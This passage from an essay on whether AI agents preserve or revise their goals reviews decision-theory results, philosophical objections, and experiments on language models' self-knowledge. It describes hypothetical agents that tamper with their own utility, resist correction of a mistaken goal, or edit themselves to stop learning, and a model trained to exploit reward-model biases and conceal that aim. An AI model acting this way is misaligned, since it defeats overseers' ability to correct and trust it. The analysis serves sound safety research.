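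Everitt and colleagues define three agents by how they calculate this total. The *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. The *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present function, but predicts that it will keep behaving as it does now whatever edit it makes. The *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts that an edit would change how it acts.

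Suppose each agent runs a small workshop and values paperclips. It scores a day by dividing the number of clips it makes by 200, up to a maximum of 1, and γ is 0.9 per day. It has three choices:

- It can keep its goal and make 100 clips a day.
- It can switch to valuing stamps, which it would score in the same way. It would then make 100 stamps a day, along with 10 clips to hold the sheets together.
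- It can adopt a goal that gives every day a perfect score. Nothing it did would then affect its score, so suppose it stopped making anything.

A constant daily score adds up to ten times that score. For example, keeping the clip goal is worth (100 ÷ 200) × 10 = 5, judged by the clip goal itself. The hedonistic agent in the table foresees how an edit would change its behaviour.

| Choice | Clips per day | Stamps per day | Realistic agent's total | Hedonistic agent's total | Ignorant agent's total |
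|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep valuing clips | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Value stamps | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Be satisfied with anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The realistic agent keeps its goal. It judges the change by that goal, so it counts only the 10 clips, which are worth 0.5, even though it can see that its stamp-loving successor would be delighted with 100 stamps.

The hedonistic agent chooses the third goal, which is satisfied by anything, because it guarantees a perfect score forever. The clip and stamp goals would each give it half that score, so it rates them equally. In Everitt and colleagues' main definition, the hedonistic agent doesn't foresee how an edit would change its behaviour. It would then value the stamp goal at 0, because it would expect to keep making clips, which the new goal ignores. It would still choose the third goal, which gives a perfect score whatever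 happens.

The ignorant agent expects to make 100 clips a day in every case, so it has no preference. If it picked at random, its choice would be worth about 1.8 on average by the standard of clips, rather than the 5 it expected. A real-world equivalent might be a robot that damages its own circuits because its model of the world doesn't include them.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that sends its moves as text. Its designers want it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 in every position. A hedonistic program would use the command and might then try only to stop anyone from undoing it. A realistic program would keep playing chess, because it would predict that using the command would make its future self stop trying to win. People who refuse the ecstasy implant in Herd and colleagues' chapter reason like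 the realistic program, and those who accept it reason like the hedonistic one.

### What the theorem proves

The result for the realistic agent is that if it starts out choosing perfectly by its original utility function, every later version it turns itself into will also choose perfectly by that function. It may still edit itself, for example by adopting a program that reaches the same decisions faster.

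The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose today's version hands over to a successor that would make a poor choice tomorrow after one particular observation, as judged by the original function. The agent's beliefs give every observation some chance, so this successor has a lower expected total than today's version would have if it stayed in charge. Choosing the successor would therefore be a mistake, and today's version makes no mistakes. The same reasoning applies to tomorrow's version, and so on. The proof doesn't cover situations that the agent's own actions will keep it from reaching, so a successor might be badly programmed for those.

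Bill Hibbard had already proved in 2012 that at least one of the best strategies for a realistic agent leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues show that every best strategy does, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard's result is a much weaker assurance, because it is true of the ignorant agent too.

Their model also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions but not to its edits as such, and that the agent's utility function doesn't score the edits. These assumptions exclude most of Bostrom's exceptions. Häggström's captor violates the first, because it reads the prisoner's code and rewards a change in it. The same would happen in the workshop example if someone offered the agent an automatic machine that makes 140 clips a day in return for converting to stamps. The agent would still make 10 clips a day for its stamps, so the workshop would produce 150 a day. The conversion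 would be worth 7.5 by the standard of clips, and the realistic agent would accept. An agent that wants to become compassionate violates the second assumption. Bostrom's case about storage doesn't arise, because memory uses no resources in the model.

Keeping the original goal is good only if the goal was good. If the designers make a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct it. If they intend the agent to learn its goal gradually from people, it may edit itself to stop learning, since further learning would lead it away from its current goal. It may also cheat without changing its goal. A chess program whose goal is a high reward on its screen could rewrite the chessboard software to display one. Omohundro similarly contrasts a robot whose goal is to win games with one whose goal is a large number in the register that counts its wins.

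### Do goals keep their meaning?

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that what an agent learns can change what its final goal means to it and whether it accepts that goal. In Totschnig's view, Omohundro and Bostrom are wrong about what goals are, because they treat an agent's final goal as separate from its understanding of the world, so that it could learn anything without affecting the goal.

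Totschnig's first example, taken from the philosopher Steve Petersen, is an AI that is turning the universe into paperclips. Once it has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it, the AI has to decide whether a piece of bent wire still counts as a paperclip. If it decides the wire doesn't count, it has no reason to make more. The designers could try to prevent this by specifying the alloy and shape without mentioning paper, but Totschnig points out that technical terms depend on theories, which can turn out to be false. An agent told to conserve phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to abandon the goal or guess what its designers would have wanted if they had known more chemistry.

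Defenders of the original argument can reply that the agent still has the goal called "make paperclips". Bostrom himself allows that an agent might need to translate its goal into new terms when its picture of the world changes. Totschnig answers that we can't predict how a superhuman AI will understand our words, so keeping the same words gives us little control.

Totschnig is right about the danger, but here he describes an agent reinterpreting its goal rather than replacing it. An agent could reject every proposal to replace its goal and still end up making something its designers wouldn't recognise as a paperclip. Everitt and colleagues' theorem avoids this difficulty by starting from a function that already gives a number to every possible history, which leaves nothing to interpret, but designers who describe a goal in English haven't supplied such a function.

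Totschnig's second argument, which he considers decisive, is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value and is otherwise "irrelevant and moot". It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. He concludes that we needn't fear an AI that blindly fills the universe with paperclips, but also that we can't hope to keep a superhuman AI under control by choosing its goal.

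This assumes that an agent pursues its goal because it thinks the goal is valid. Some people do, and they may stop when they lose faith in a cause. But the agent in the workshop makes clips because its program selects whichever action has the highest total. It might conclude that clips have no deeper justification and still make them, because that conclusion doesn't change any of the totals. To reach his conclusion, Totschnig has to assume that the agent also cares about having valid goals, which means validity was already part of what it was pursuing.

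Bostrom argues that his position holds even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh such beliefs, or it might be very intelligent without ever forming them.

### Agents that make mistakes or settle for enough

The computer scientist Louise Dennis finds a different weakness in the argument in her reply to Totschnig, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). The argument assumes that the agent can predict the effects of its actions perfectly. No agent can, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. An agent might therefore refuse every edit it expected to change its goal and still make an edit that changed it unexpectedly.

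This shows that goals can change by accident, as people's often do. Dennis also thinks some systems will change their goals on purpose, because few real systems calculate the best possible action. With limited time or memory, a system may take the first action that seems good enough. It may also prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected score.

Some branches of AI don't define goals as quantities to be maximised. In planning research, a goal is usually a state of affairs that the system either brings about or doesn't, such as having enough paperclips. Suppose the workshop agent wanted only ten clips a day. It would still get ten clips if it switched to stamps, so its present goal would give it no reason to refuse. The case for goal preservation is therefore strongest for agents that always want more of something, because they lose the most from any distraction.

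Dennis is less impressed by Totschnig's idea that higher values could free an agent from a fixed goal. A programmer could build an agent that makes paperclips in order to serve humanity and stops when people have enough of them. Such an agent would pick up and drop goals flexibly, and most people would probably call it autonomous. But its final goal would be to serve humanity, and it would still be unclear whether it could change that goal.

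### Would a more intelligent agent think again?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to a wider argument that relies on this one. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Many writers combine it with the claim that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control, and conclude that AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon think that "intelligence" means different things in the two claims.

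The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal, whereas the prediction of superintelligence concerns general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, only better. That includes reflecting on their goals. Müller and Cannon suggest that a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a poor way to spend a life and give it up. They see no reason why a superintelligent machine couldn't do the same. Anyone who denies this, they write, would have to claim that the machine couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them afterwards, or would revise them but not act on the revision.

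Häggström accepts the third of these, with exceptions for cases like the captor's ultimatum. He grants that a superintelligent AI could think about its goals and sometimes would. But to decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, it needs a standard for comparing them. Since it hasn't yet changed its goal, that standard is still the number of paperclips, by which making paperclips is nearly always the better goal.

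Müller and Cannon also ask why a program built to win at the board game Go could realise that killing people would improve its chances, but not that killing people is bad. Häggström replies that it can consider both thoughts. Superintelligence helps it avoid false beliefs as well as reach true ones, and if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing is bad is false whenever the killing has no effect on its wins. If "bad" instead means "causing suffering", the program can agree that killing is bad and kill anyway, because it isn't trying to prevent suffering.

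The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals, which is part of what he was trying to defend.

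If Häggström counts any goal that an agent gives up on reflection as not really final, his argument is circular and no example could refute it. He would then be making a claim about the word "final" and would still have to show that real machines have goals of that kind. His own account suggests that humans may not have them. He attributes our flexibility to confusion about what we want, which makes some of us try out one aim after another. Müller and Cannon can accept this explanation and ask why an AI should be any less confused.

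Häggström also relies on how he uses the word "goal" when he rules out the fourth possibility, that an AI revises its goal but doesn't act on the revision. He takes an AI's goal to be whatever its actions aim at, which is true of built-in goals. But an AI could easily revise a stated goal and go on behaving as before, as the office assistant did when it decided that "save money" included the cost of waiting.

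Häggström describes one way reflection alone could change the machine's goal. An objectively true morality would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover it, and any such agent who knew it would have to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it holds, though he doesn't think anyone can rule it out. He adds that even if it holds, it might not save us, because if the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, the machine might replace humans with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

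### The timing problem

In 2025, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raised another objection, which they called the timing problem. People reason badly about means when they have a goal and fail to do what it requires. Suppose a woman practises the piano every day because she wants to play well, then loses interest and stops. She practised for as long as she had the goal, so she never failed to do what it required. Similarly, an AI that abandons its goal needn't have made any mistake about means, because it no longer has that goal when it stops pursuing it.

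A thought experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests a reply. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He wouldn't regret the pill after taking it, but he refuses it because he doesn't want people to die now and can predict what he would do. The realistic agent in the workshop is in the same position. It still values clips when it compares 5 with 0.5, and all the clips it would lose are still in the future.

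The toxin puzzle helps show why the timing doesn't justify the agent's edit. Gauthier's critics say that by the afternoon, Anna should consider only the consequences from then on. An agent deciding whether to edit its goal can follow the same advice and still have a reason to refuse, because losing the clips would be a future consequence of the edit.

The objection does hold for changes that nobody chooses. The pianist didn't take a pill to end her interest, and she may not have seen the change coming. An agent whose goal drifts as it learns might be like her, and calling it irrational wouldn't explain anything. But if it could foresee the drift and prevent it with little effort, its present goal would give it a reason to do so.

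### An objective the agent can find

The realistic agent's goal is unusually easy to protect. Its utility function is explicit, and the agent knows what the function contains and which edits would replace it. The function is also separate from the agent's beliefs and planning, so the agent can improve those without changing the function. Everitt and colleagues say future work should drop the assumption that the agent knows how its actions will modify it.

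Dennett's chess program has an explicit evaluation function, but its habit of bringing the queen out early comes from how that function and the search interact. A deeper search might find that opponents will chase the queen around the board, and the habit could disappear without any change to the evaluation function. If the habit counted as one of the program's goals, an upgrade that seemed to affect only its planning would have changed that goal, and a check on edits to the evaluation function would not have detected the change.

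Omohundro recognises that designers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm. He expects the system to make them explicit, since until then it can't make sure that later edits will serve them. He also expects it to remove inconsistencies. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles, spending money on every trip and ending up no better off. A system that eliminated every such weakness would behave as if it had a single utility function. Bostrom is more cautious about a similar argument concerning inconsistent beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker may lose little by having inconsistent beliefs, and it saves the effort of making them consistent.

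A system that writes its goals down also has to get them right. Suppose the office assistant decides to protect its objective before it upgrades itself. It could record "lowest invoice", a goal it hasn't been following, or the £15 its choices add for each day of waiting, a preference nobody meant it to have. Everitt and colleagues' theorem would apply only once the assistant had chosen one of these and begun to maximise it.

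## Does a language model know its top-level goal?

The office assistant had to work out what its objective was before it could protect it. Herd thinks capable language-model agents will face the same question during ordinary work, without anyone inviting them to rewrite themselves.

### Herd's argument

Herd imagines an agent whose user wants to know how good a product is. It collects reviews and breaks the job into parts, one of which is to separate the real reviews from the fake ones. After a long stretch of sorting, it has to recall what the sorting was for before it can decide what to do next. His argument starts from this habit:

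1. On a long task, an agent often has to go back from a subgoal to the goal it served, so developers train agents to do this well.
2. Going back in this way eventually leads to the user's request. The agent can then hand over its results, or ask why it was following the request.
3. The request is the top-level goal only in the sense that something marks it as one. Tomorrow the agent will follow a different request, so there must be a further explanation of what it does.
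4. That explanation lies in the agent's weights, and neither the agent nor its developers know exactly which goals the weights imply.
5. An agent that misunderstands its goal is likely to fail at it, so it has a reason to find out.
6. The answer it reaches may not be the one its developers intended.

The fifth step is meant to avoid a conflict with the argument that idealised agents would preserve their goals. An agent sent to fetch coffee has a reason to check whether its user wants a cup of coffee or a bag of beans, even though it has no reason to swap the errand for another.

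An experiment on older models gives the first step some support. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 quadratic equations that factoring wouldn't solve, told them to try factoring first, and recorded when they switched to the quadratic formula. The researchers also interrupted the models at intervals to ask whether it was time to switch. A perfect planner would switch as soon as its answer became yes. They concluded that more capable models came closer to this pattern, and that these models' preferences were also less stable. Herd regards this as the nearest earlier work to his own concern, but it doesn't test whether models that change methods go on to question the request itself.

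The sixth step depends on how far the agent's reasoning goes beyond the situations it met in training. People make small jumps of this kind. Someone asked for five dollars might wonder what they would do the next hundred times. An agent might ask how its goals would apply if it ran the world, a question that its training on everyday requests may have done little to settle. Herd lists some conclusions it could reach:

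- Its goal is to be helpful, harmless and honest in the way its developers meant.
- Being helpful has only ever meant acting on suggestions in the text in front of it, and it can write those suggestions without any humans.
- Harmlessness matters most, and it requires forcing people to be safe.
- Its strongest training was in solving hard problems, so that is what it is for.
- It has no general goal, only a great many small ones, such as talking about pivot tables when a user asks about them.
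- A goal that a script keeps inserting into its prompt is an attempt to control it, and not its own goal.

Herd admits that some of these may not make sense on closer inspection. He also accepts that the number of conceivable goals proves nothing, since training picks out particular ones. He worries that several goals would explain the good behaviour developers have seen so far, and he doubts that the intended one is more likely than all the others combined. He calls this estimate very inexact. To improve it, researchers would need to know which goals networks tend to learn from a given kind of training, as well as which ones a person can think of.

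### Fixing a goal in place

Reasoning could also make a model's goals harder to change. A model now takes up whatever goal a user suggests and drops it when the task is over. Herd compares such goals to a liquid that might turn solid. An agent with several open-ended goals can't pursue them all at full effort. Once it notices this, it has a reason to rank them and to stop its later self from neglecting the important ones. If it has a memory, it could do so by recording firm beliefs about its priorities.

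Herd once hoped that this would happen early, while an agent still accepted the goals its developers had given it. He now thinks that is unlikely by default. Before committing its future self, an agent would want to be sure which goals mattered most, and that would start the inspection he worries about. In a long conversation with Herd, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. He had asked it leading questions, so the conversation shows only that the model could produce the idea, and he presents it as an anecdote.

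Herd also gives reasons why none of this may happen. A model that acts kindly may settle on kind goals no matter how long it reasons. It may decide that it isn't a goal-directed system and doesn't need to become one, although Herd doubts this would last once a user told it to pursue something to the best of its ability. A network's idea of its goal is bound to be fuzzy, but closer inspection may change only the details.

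Training on long tasks should help too, because a model that abandons its task gets a low score. But Herd expects this pressure to weaken as failures become rarer. Suppose a model abandons its task in 1 attempt out of 100. In 10,000 attempts, training penalises it about 100 times. Once the rate has dropped to 1 in 100,000, another 10,000 attempts will probably contain no failures to correct. The model could still abandon its task in a situation that pushes it harder to reconsider its goal.

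Developers could provoke such reasoning in training and penalise it. They could also have a fresh copy of the model check each plan against a written constitution before the agent acts or saves anything to memory. Herd thinks these measures could delay the problem but probably not prevent it forever. The agent would still have to reason well about its subgoals and about what users mean, and it would be odd for a system to understand people and software but not itself.

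### Next-token prediction and following instructions

The commenter who raised the example of thirst also drew a comparison with language models, whose most fundamental goal, in the commenter's view, is to predict a token. A model can reason about this goal and might even come to prefer not to pursue it, but it can't stop. The commenter added that after later training, a model no longer necessarily predicts what would have come next in its training data, though it still predicts some token. The commenter also acknowledged that a model might get itself shut down, but only by producing output.

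The commenter conceded that the machinery doesn't dictate instruction-following in the same way, but thought instruction-following was nearly as deeply ingrained. Developers have used enormous computing power to make models follow instructions, or at least do something that counted as following them during training. This may have shaped models more thoroughly than anything has shaped human brains to have particular thoughts. The commenter therefore doubted that a model could reason its way out of following instructions, but expected plenty of other problems, including models that learn a subtly wrong version of the goal or creatively misread an instruction.

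The comparison runs together what a model's architecture forces it to do, what training rewarded and what the model pursues.

| | Does the architecture force it? | Did training reward it? | Does a trained assistant pursue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving probabilities for the next token | Yes | No, because it happens whatever the weights are | No |
| Predicting text accurately | No | Yes, in pretraining | Probably not |
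| Following instructions | No | Yes, in later training | Usually, but it refuses some requests |

Giving a probability for every token can't be a goal in any useful sense, because an untrained network with random weights does it too. It doesn't favour one outcome over another, whereas thirst favours drinking. A model can even end its reply, because one of the tokens marks the end of the text and the program running the model stops when it appears. Herd's own comparison, between producing tokens and human thinking, is better. He says that hunger strikers could stop eating but couldn't stop thinking.

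Assistants don't behave as if their goal were accurate prediction, although a system could have that goal. Such a system could make its predictions come true by writing the same word over and over, since repetitive text is easy to predict. An assistant asked for a history of Rome normally writes one, though models do sometimes get stuck repeating themselves.

Instruction-following is more like thirst, since it influences what a model does without dictating it. The commenter is right that heavy training makes it hard to dislodge. The weights that make a model follow instructions also produce its reasoning, so an argument against following instructions has to come from a network that developers trained to follow them. But the amount of training poorly predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, for the reason Herd gives about fading pressure.

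Following instructions can also differ from doing what counted as following them in training. Suppose the office assistant saw only messages from its manager during training. "Do what the manager asks" and "do what the latest message asks" would then have produced the same behaviour and earned the same scores. If a supplier later emails to suggest a more expensive contract, only the second goal would lead the assistant to sign it. An assistant that signs is following a goal that fitted its training as well as the intended one did, rather than reasoning its way out of that training.

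Herd granted that he had often meant reinterpreting goals, but he still thought some cases might count as changing them, and he gave an example. Developers often remind a coding agent of its task by repeating the user's request in its prompt. The agent may believe that its primary goal is to solve the problem and act accordingly, then notice other reasons to think its goal is something else. Its stated goal would then have changed completely, while its weights stayed the same. The new belief might describe the agent's built-in goal correctly or might only replace one mistaken belief with another, but it could affect the agent's behaviour just as much either way.

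### Why people's values are harder to reason away

Herd doesn't think reasoning makes people's values unpredictable. A kind ten-year-old is unlikely to be a sadist at twenty, despite doing a great deal of thinking in between. Drawing on the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Herd expects language models to be less stable because they lack some of the brain mechanisms that people have.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. A "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, builds up knowledge and habits over a lifetime. A "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes largely specify, such as those behind thirst and hunger. Its signals act as rewards and punishments, which the Learning Subsystem learns to predict. When someone considers a plan, these predictions make it feel attractive or unattractive, and people tend to drop thoughts that feel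 bad. Byrnes argues that some of these innate circuits respond to other people's feelings and approval.

On this account, social drives keep affecting people while they reason about what to value. Huckleberry Finn, for example, reasoned correctly from his principles that he should turn Jim in, and he felt sick as he paddled off to do it. A language model in use has no separate system that rewards or punishes its thoughts. Herd thinks that what people call its values are more like habits, and that it is therefore freer than a person to reason itself into a new interpretation of its goals.

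The contrast shows a weakness in the commenter's comparison between training and the shaping of human thoughts. If Byrnes is right, evolution mostly didn't determine which particular thoughts people have, but it built in the drives that evaluate them, so instruction-following should be compared with those drives.

Herd may still exaggerate a model's freedom. A model's kind habits affect how it reasons about kindness, since the same weights produce both. But the model lacks a second source of resistance if its reasoning goes wrong. People have one, but it isn't reliable. Himmler felt sympathy and overrode it, and Herd notes that some normal-seeming children grow up to advocate genocide.

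### Can models describe what training taught them?

Herd's agent would have to find out what its weights imply. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles over safe ones, without describing it in words, and then asked the models about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a typical exchange, in which a model is asked about its predisposition when choosing between lotteries and answers "Risk-seeking".

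In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these tests with other models. One model learned to make risky choices and another to write insecure code. The rest learned a game in which the player has to get someone to say a secret word without saying it first. The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and "Which word do you want the user to say?" With the larger of two kinds of training, 100 per cent of answers showed awareness of the behaviour for risk, 82 per cent for code, and 72 and 68 per cent for the two secret words.

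Bozoukov and colleagues produced nearly the same answers by adding one fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity. This suggests that the numbers may simply make anything to do with risk more prominent, so that the model both chooses gambles and uses the word "risk" about itself, without consulting any record of its choices. The effect was also specific to each subject. When the researchers added the numbers for risk and asked the model about its code, or added the numbers for code and asked about risk, at most 22 per cent of its answers counted as self-aware.

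Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues set a harder test in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made by 100 imaginary customers, such as Macbeth, who was always buying a flat. Each customer had five randomly chosen weights between –100 and 100, one for each feature of the product, and picked the option with the higher total. If Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of –40, a flat with the highest ceilings on offer and a middling floor area scores 80 × 1 – 40 × 0.5 = 60. A flat with middling ceilings and the smallest floor area scores 80 × 0.5 – 40 × 0 = 40, so he picks the first. The £15 that the office assistant adds for each day of waiting is the same kind of weight.

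The training examples never mentioned the weights. After training, the weights the models reported correlated with those behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The same models' reports before training correlated at only 0.10 and –0.01, so common sense about flats wouldn't have been enough to produce the later correlations. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own earlier answers, because each question came in a fresh conversation. When the researchers trained them to report the weights of half the customers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

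A model can have such a preference well before it can report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) followed a model with 32 billion weights through similar training. Early on, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller models from the same family learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their preferences accurately.

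Atkinson and colleagues looked for the difference inside the network, which processes text in a series of layers. In the later version of the model, the preferences took effect five or six layers earlier. They suspect that a model can put into words only what is available in early enough layers. To test this, they took a smaller model that had failed to report its preferences and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

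They also compared 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair made similar choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they measured which parts of its latest training contributed to its choices and which to its reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means the same pattern. If this works outside the laboratory, developers could get some idea of whether a model's account of its goals comes from the mechanisms that drive its behaviour, even when they can't check the account itself.

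### Do the reports keep up with the model?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that evidence like this doesn't show that models inspect their own states. They say a proper test must require information that the input doesn't reveal, and must show that the model not only uses its states but also represents them as its own. They add that accurate reports in experiments like Plunkett's could come from facts the model has stored about itself. Similarly, a man might call himself impatient because people have always told him he is, without having noticed it himself.

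A stored fact would be enough for Herd's argument, since it would give the agent a correct stated goal. But stored facts can go out of date. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) checked whether models' descriptions of themselves keep up with further training. Training a model on wrong trivia answers or insecure code makes it harmful in unrelated ways. They produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1, then tried to undo it by training the models on correct answers or secure code.

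On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 at the start to 0.53, then fell to 0.19 after the repair. Across 15 models, these ratings correlated with measured harmfulness at 0.79. But the repair lowered the self-ratings more than it lowered harmfulness. In the trivia models, self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales aren't equivalent, partly because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Even so, the self-ratings alone would have made the repair look more successful than it was.

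### Knowledge of oneself or of AI assistants in general?

These experiments tested tendencies that researchers had just put into a model, whereas *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) studied tendencies that models already had. Blandfort and Pawar measured the behaviour of nine models on nine tests, running three of the models both with and without extended reasoning. One test recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, in each of many school and university subjects. Blandfort and Pawar then asked the models to predict their own rates.

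| What the researchers used to predict a model's behaviour | Average correlation with its behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

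The models therefore seem to have known something about how AI assistants behave but very little about how they differed from one another. The largest models were no better at predicting these differences. The only clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their predictions became more flattering. From a description alone, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than those of AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback on any subject.

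*Looking Inward* (2024) seems to conflict with this result. It found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the results differ because a model can work out its response to one prompt by doing some of the processing it would do anyway, whereas no single run of the network contains the rate of a behaviour across many situations. They also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models' predictions improved on the kind of question they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training.

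If that explanation is right, an agent may also have trouble finding its top-level goal, since that too is a pattern across many situations. The closest experiment involves a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning, and to hide this aim. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked it 100 general questions about its behaviour, and its answers revealed 2 of the 52 biases it was known to exploit. They then attached an add-on trained on hundreds of other models to make each one describe its own quirk. With the add-on, the model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never mentioned trying to get high scores, the aim that connected them.

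This is only one model, and its training to conceal the aim may explain why it did not state it. The add-on had also learned to report only one behaviour at a time. Still, the result shows that a system can list many of its habits without stating the goal behind them. Shenoy and colleagues also found that the add-on worked less well on habits that were already in a model when they began training it. The share of correct answers fell from 22 to 8 per cent for one such habit and from 26 to 10 per cent for another. A top-level goal from a model's original training would presumably be at least as hard to bring out.

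These results fit Herd's claim that agents could be badly wrong about their goals. They give less support to the idea that an agent would discover its true goal by thinking about it. The agent might instead settle on a plausible account of what AI assistants want.

### What developers tell models about their values

Developers can also supply an answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company hopes Claude will have. Anthropic wants Claude to examine these values and come to hold them as its own. It invites Claude to question anything in the document and wants to hear about disagreements that remain after reflection. It admits that its training methods are imperfect, so parts of Claude's character may not match the description.

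Anthropic limits what this reflection should lead to. It asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and doesn't want that priority to depend on Claude's reasoning from its other values. There are also a few things Claude should never do, such as help create biological weapons capable of mass casualties. If an argument for doing one of these things seems compelling, Claude may call it interesting but should still refuse. Anthropic is trying to give Claude something like the resistance that Byrnes attributes to human drives, so that a clever argument isn't enough to change what the model does.

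OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, takes a narrower approach. The assistant may pursue only goals that follow from the document and the instructions that apply to it. It must not adopt other goals, such as self-preservation, as ends in themselves. An assistant reasoning about why it was following a user's request would find an answer in the document, but would not be permitted to replace that answer with its own.

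Developers can train a model on its constitution as well as show it the text. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that models' descriptions of themselves come mainly from training text about AI assistants, which would include a constitution. A model could therefore accurately recite its constitution when asked about its top-level goal, whether or not its weights implement that goal.

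## When stated goals and training conflict, which does a model follow?

A model that recites its constitution accurately may not follow it, just as people who sincerely intend to exercise often don't. The simplest check is to ask a model what it values, give it a decision, and compare the values it stated with the choice it makes.

### Stated values and advice

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) made this comparison using requests for advice in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. Their test, VALDI, contains 4,941 situations in which someone asks for guidance. They removed every explicit mention of values, so the model had to infer what was at stake. The test uses ten basic values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, achievement, tradition and benevolence.

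For each situation, the model first indicated whether advice to the person should encourage each value, discourage it or stay neutral. It also wrote two replies to the person, one immediately and one after reasoning in four steps. Two other models then labeled which values each reply encouraged or discouraged. A reply that didn't touch on a value counted as neutral on that value.

The main score measures how well these labels match. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business. The model says that advice should encourage five of the values, stay neutral on four and discourage one. Its reply encourages three of the five and doesn't mention anything else. For each label, the score is twice the number of matches, divided by the number of times the label appears in the two lists together:

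- Encourage: (2 × 3) ÷ (5 + 3) = 0.75
- Neutral: (2 × 4) ÷ (4 + 7) = 0.73
- Discourage: (2 × 0) ÷ (1 + 0) = 0

The three scores average 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match, although seven of the ten labels match. Rakshit and colleagues compared four models on the same 500 situations.

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Change | Labels chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | –0.038 | 0.303 |
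| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | +0.021 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | –0.045 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | –0.043 | 0.302 |

All four models did better than chance, but reasoning before replying lowered agreement in three of them. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation" because the model appears to reason from principles without bringing its advice closer to them.

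The effect is small. Across all 4,941 situations, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.451 to 0.422. Another measure counts the steps between the model's labels and those of its reply. Going from "encourage" to "neutral" is one step and from "encourage" to "discourage" is two, so with ten values a reply can differ by at most 20 steps. GPT-4o's immediate replies differed by about 3.4 steps on average, and those after reasoning by about 3.6.

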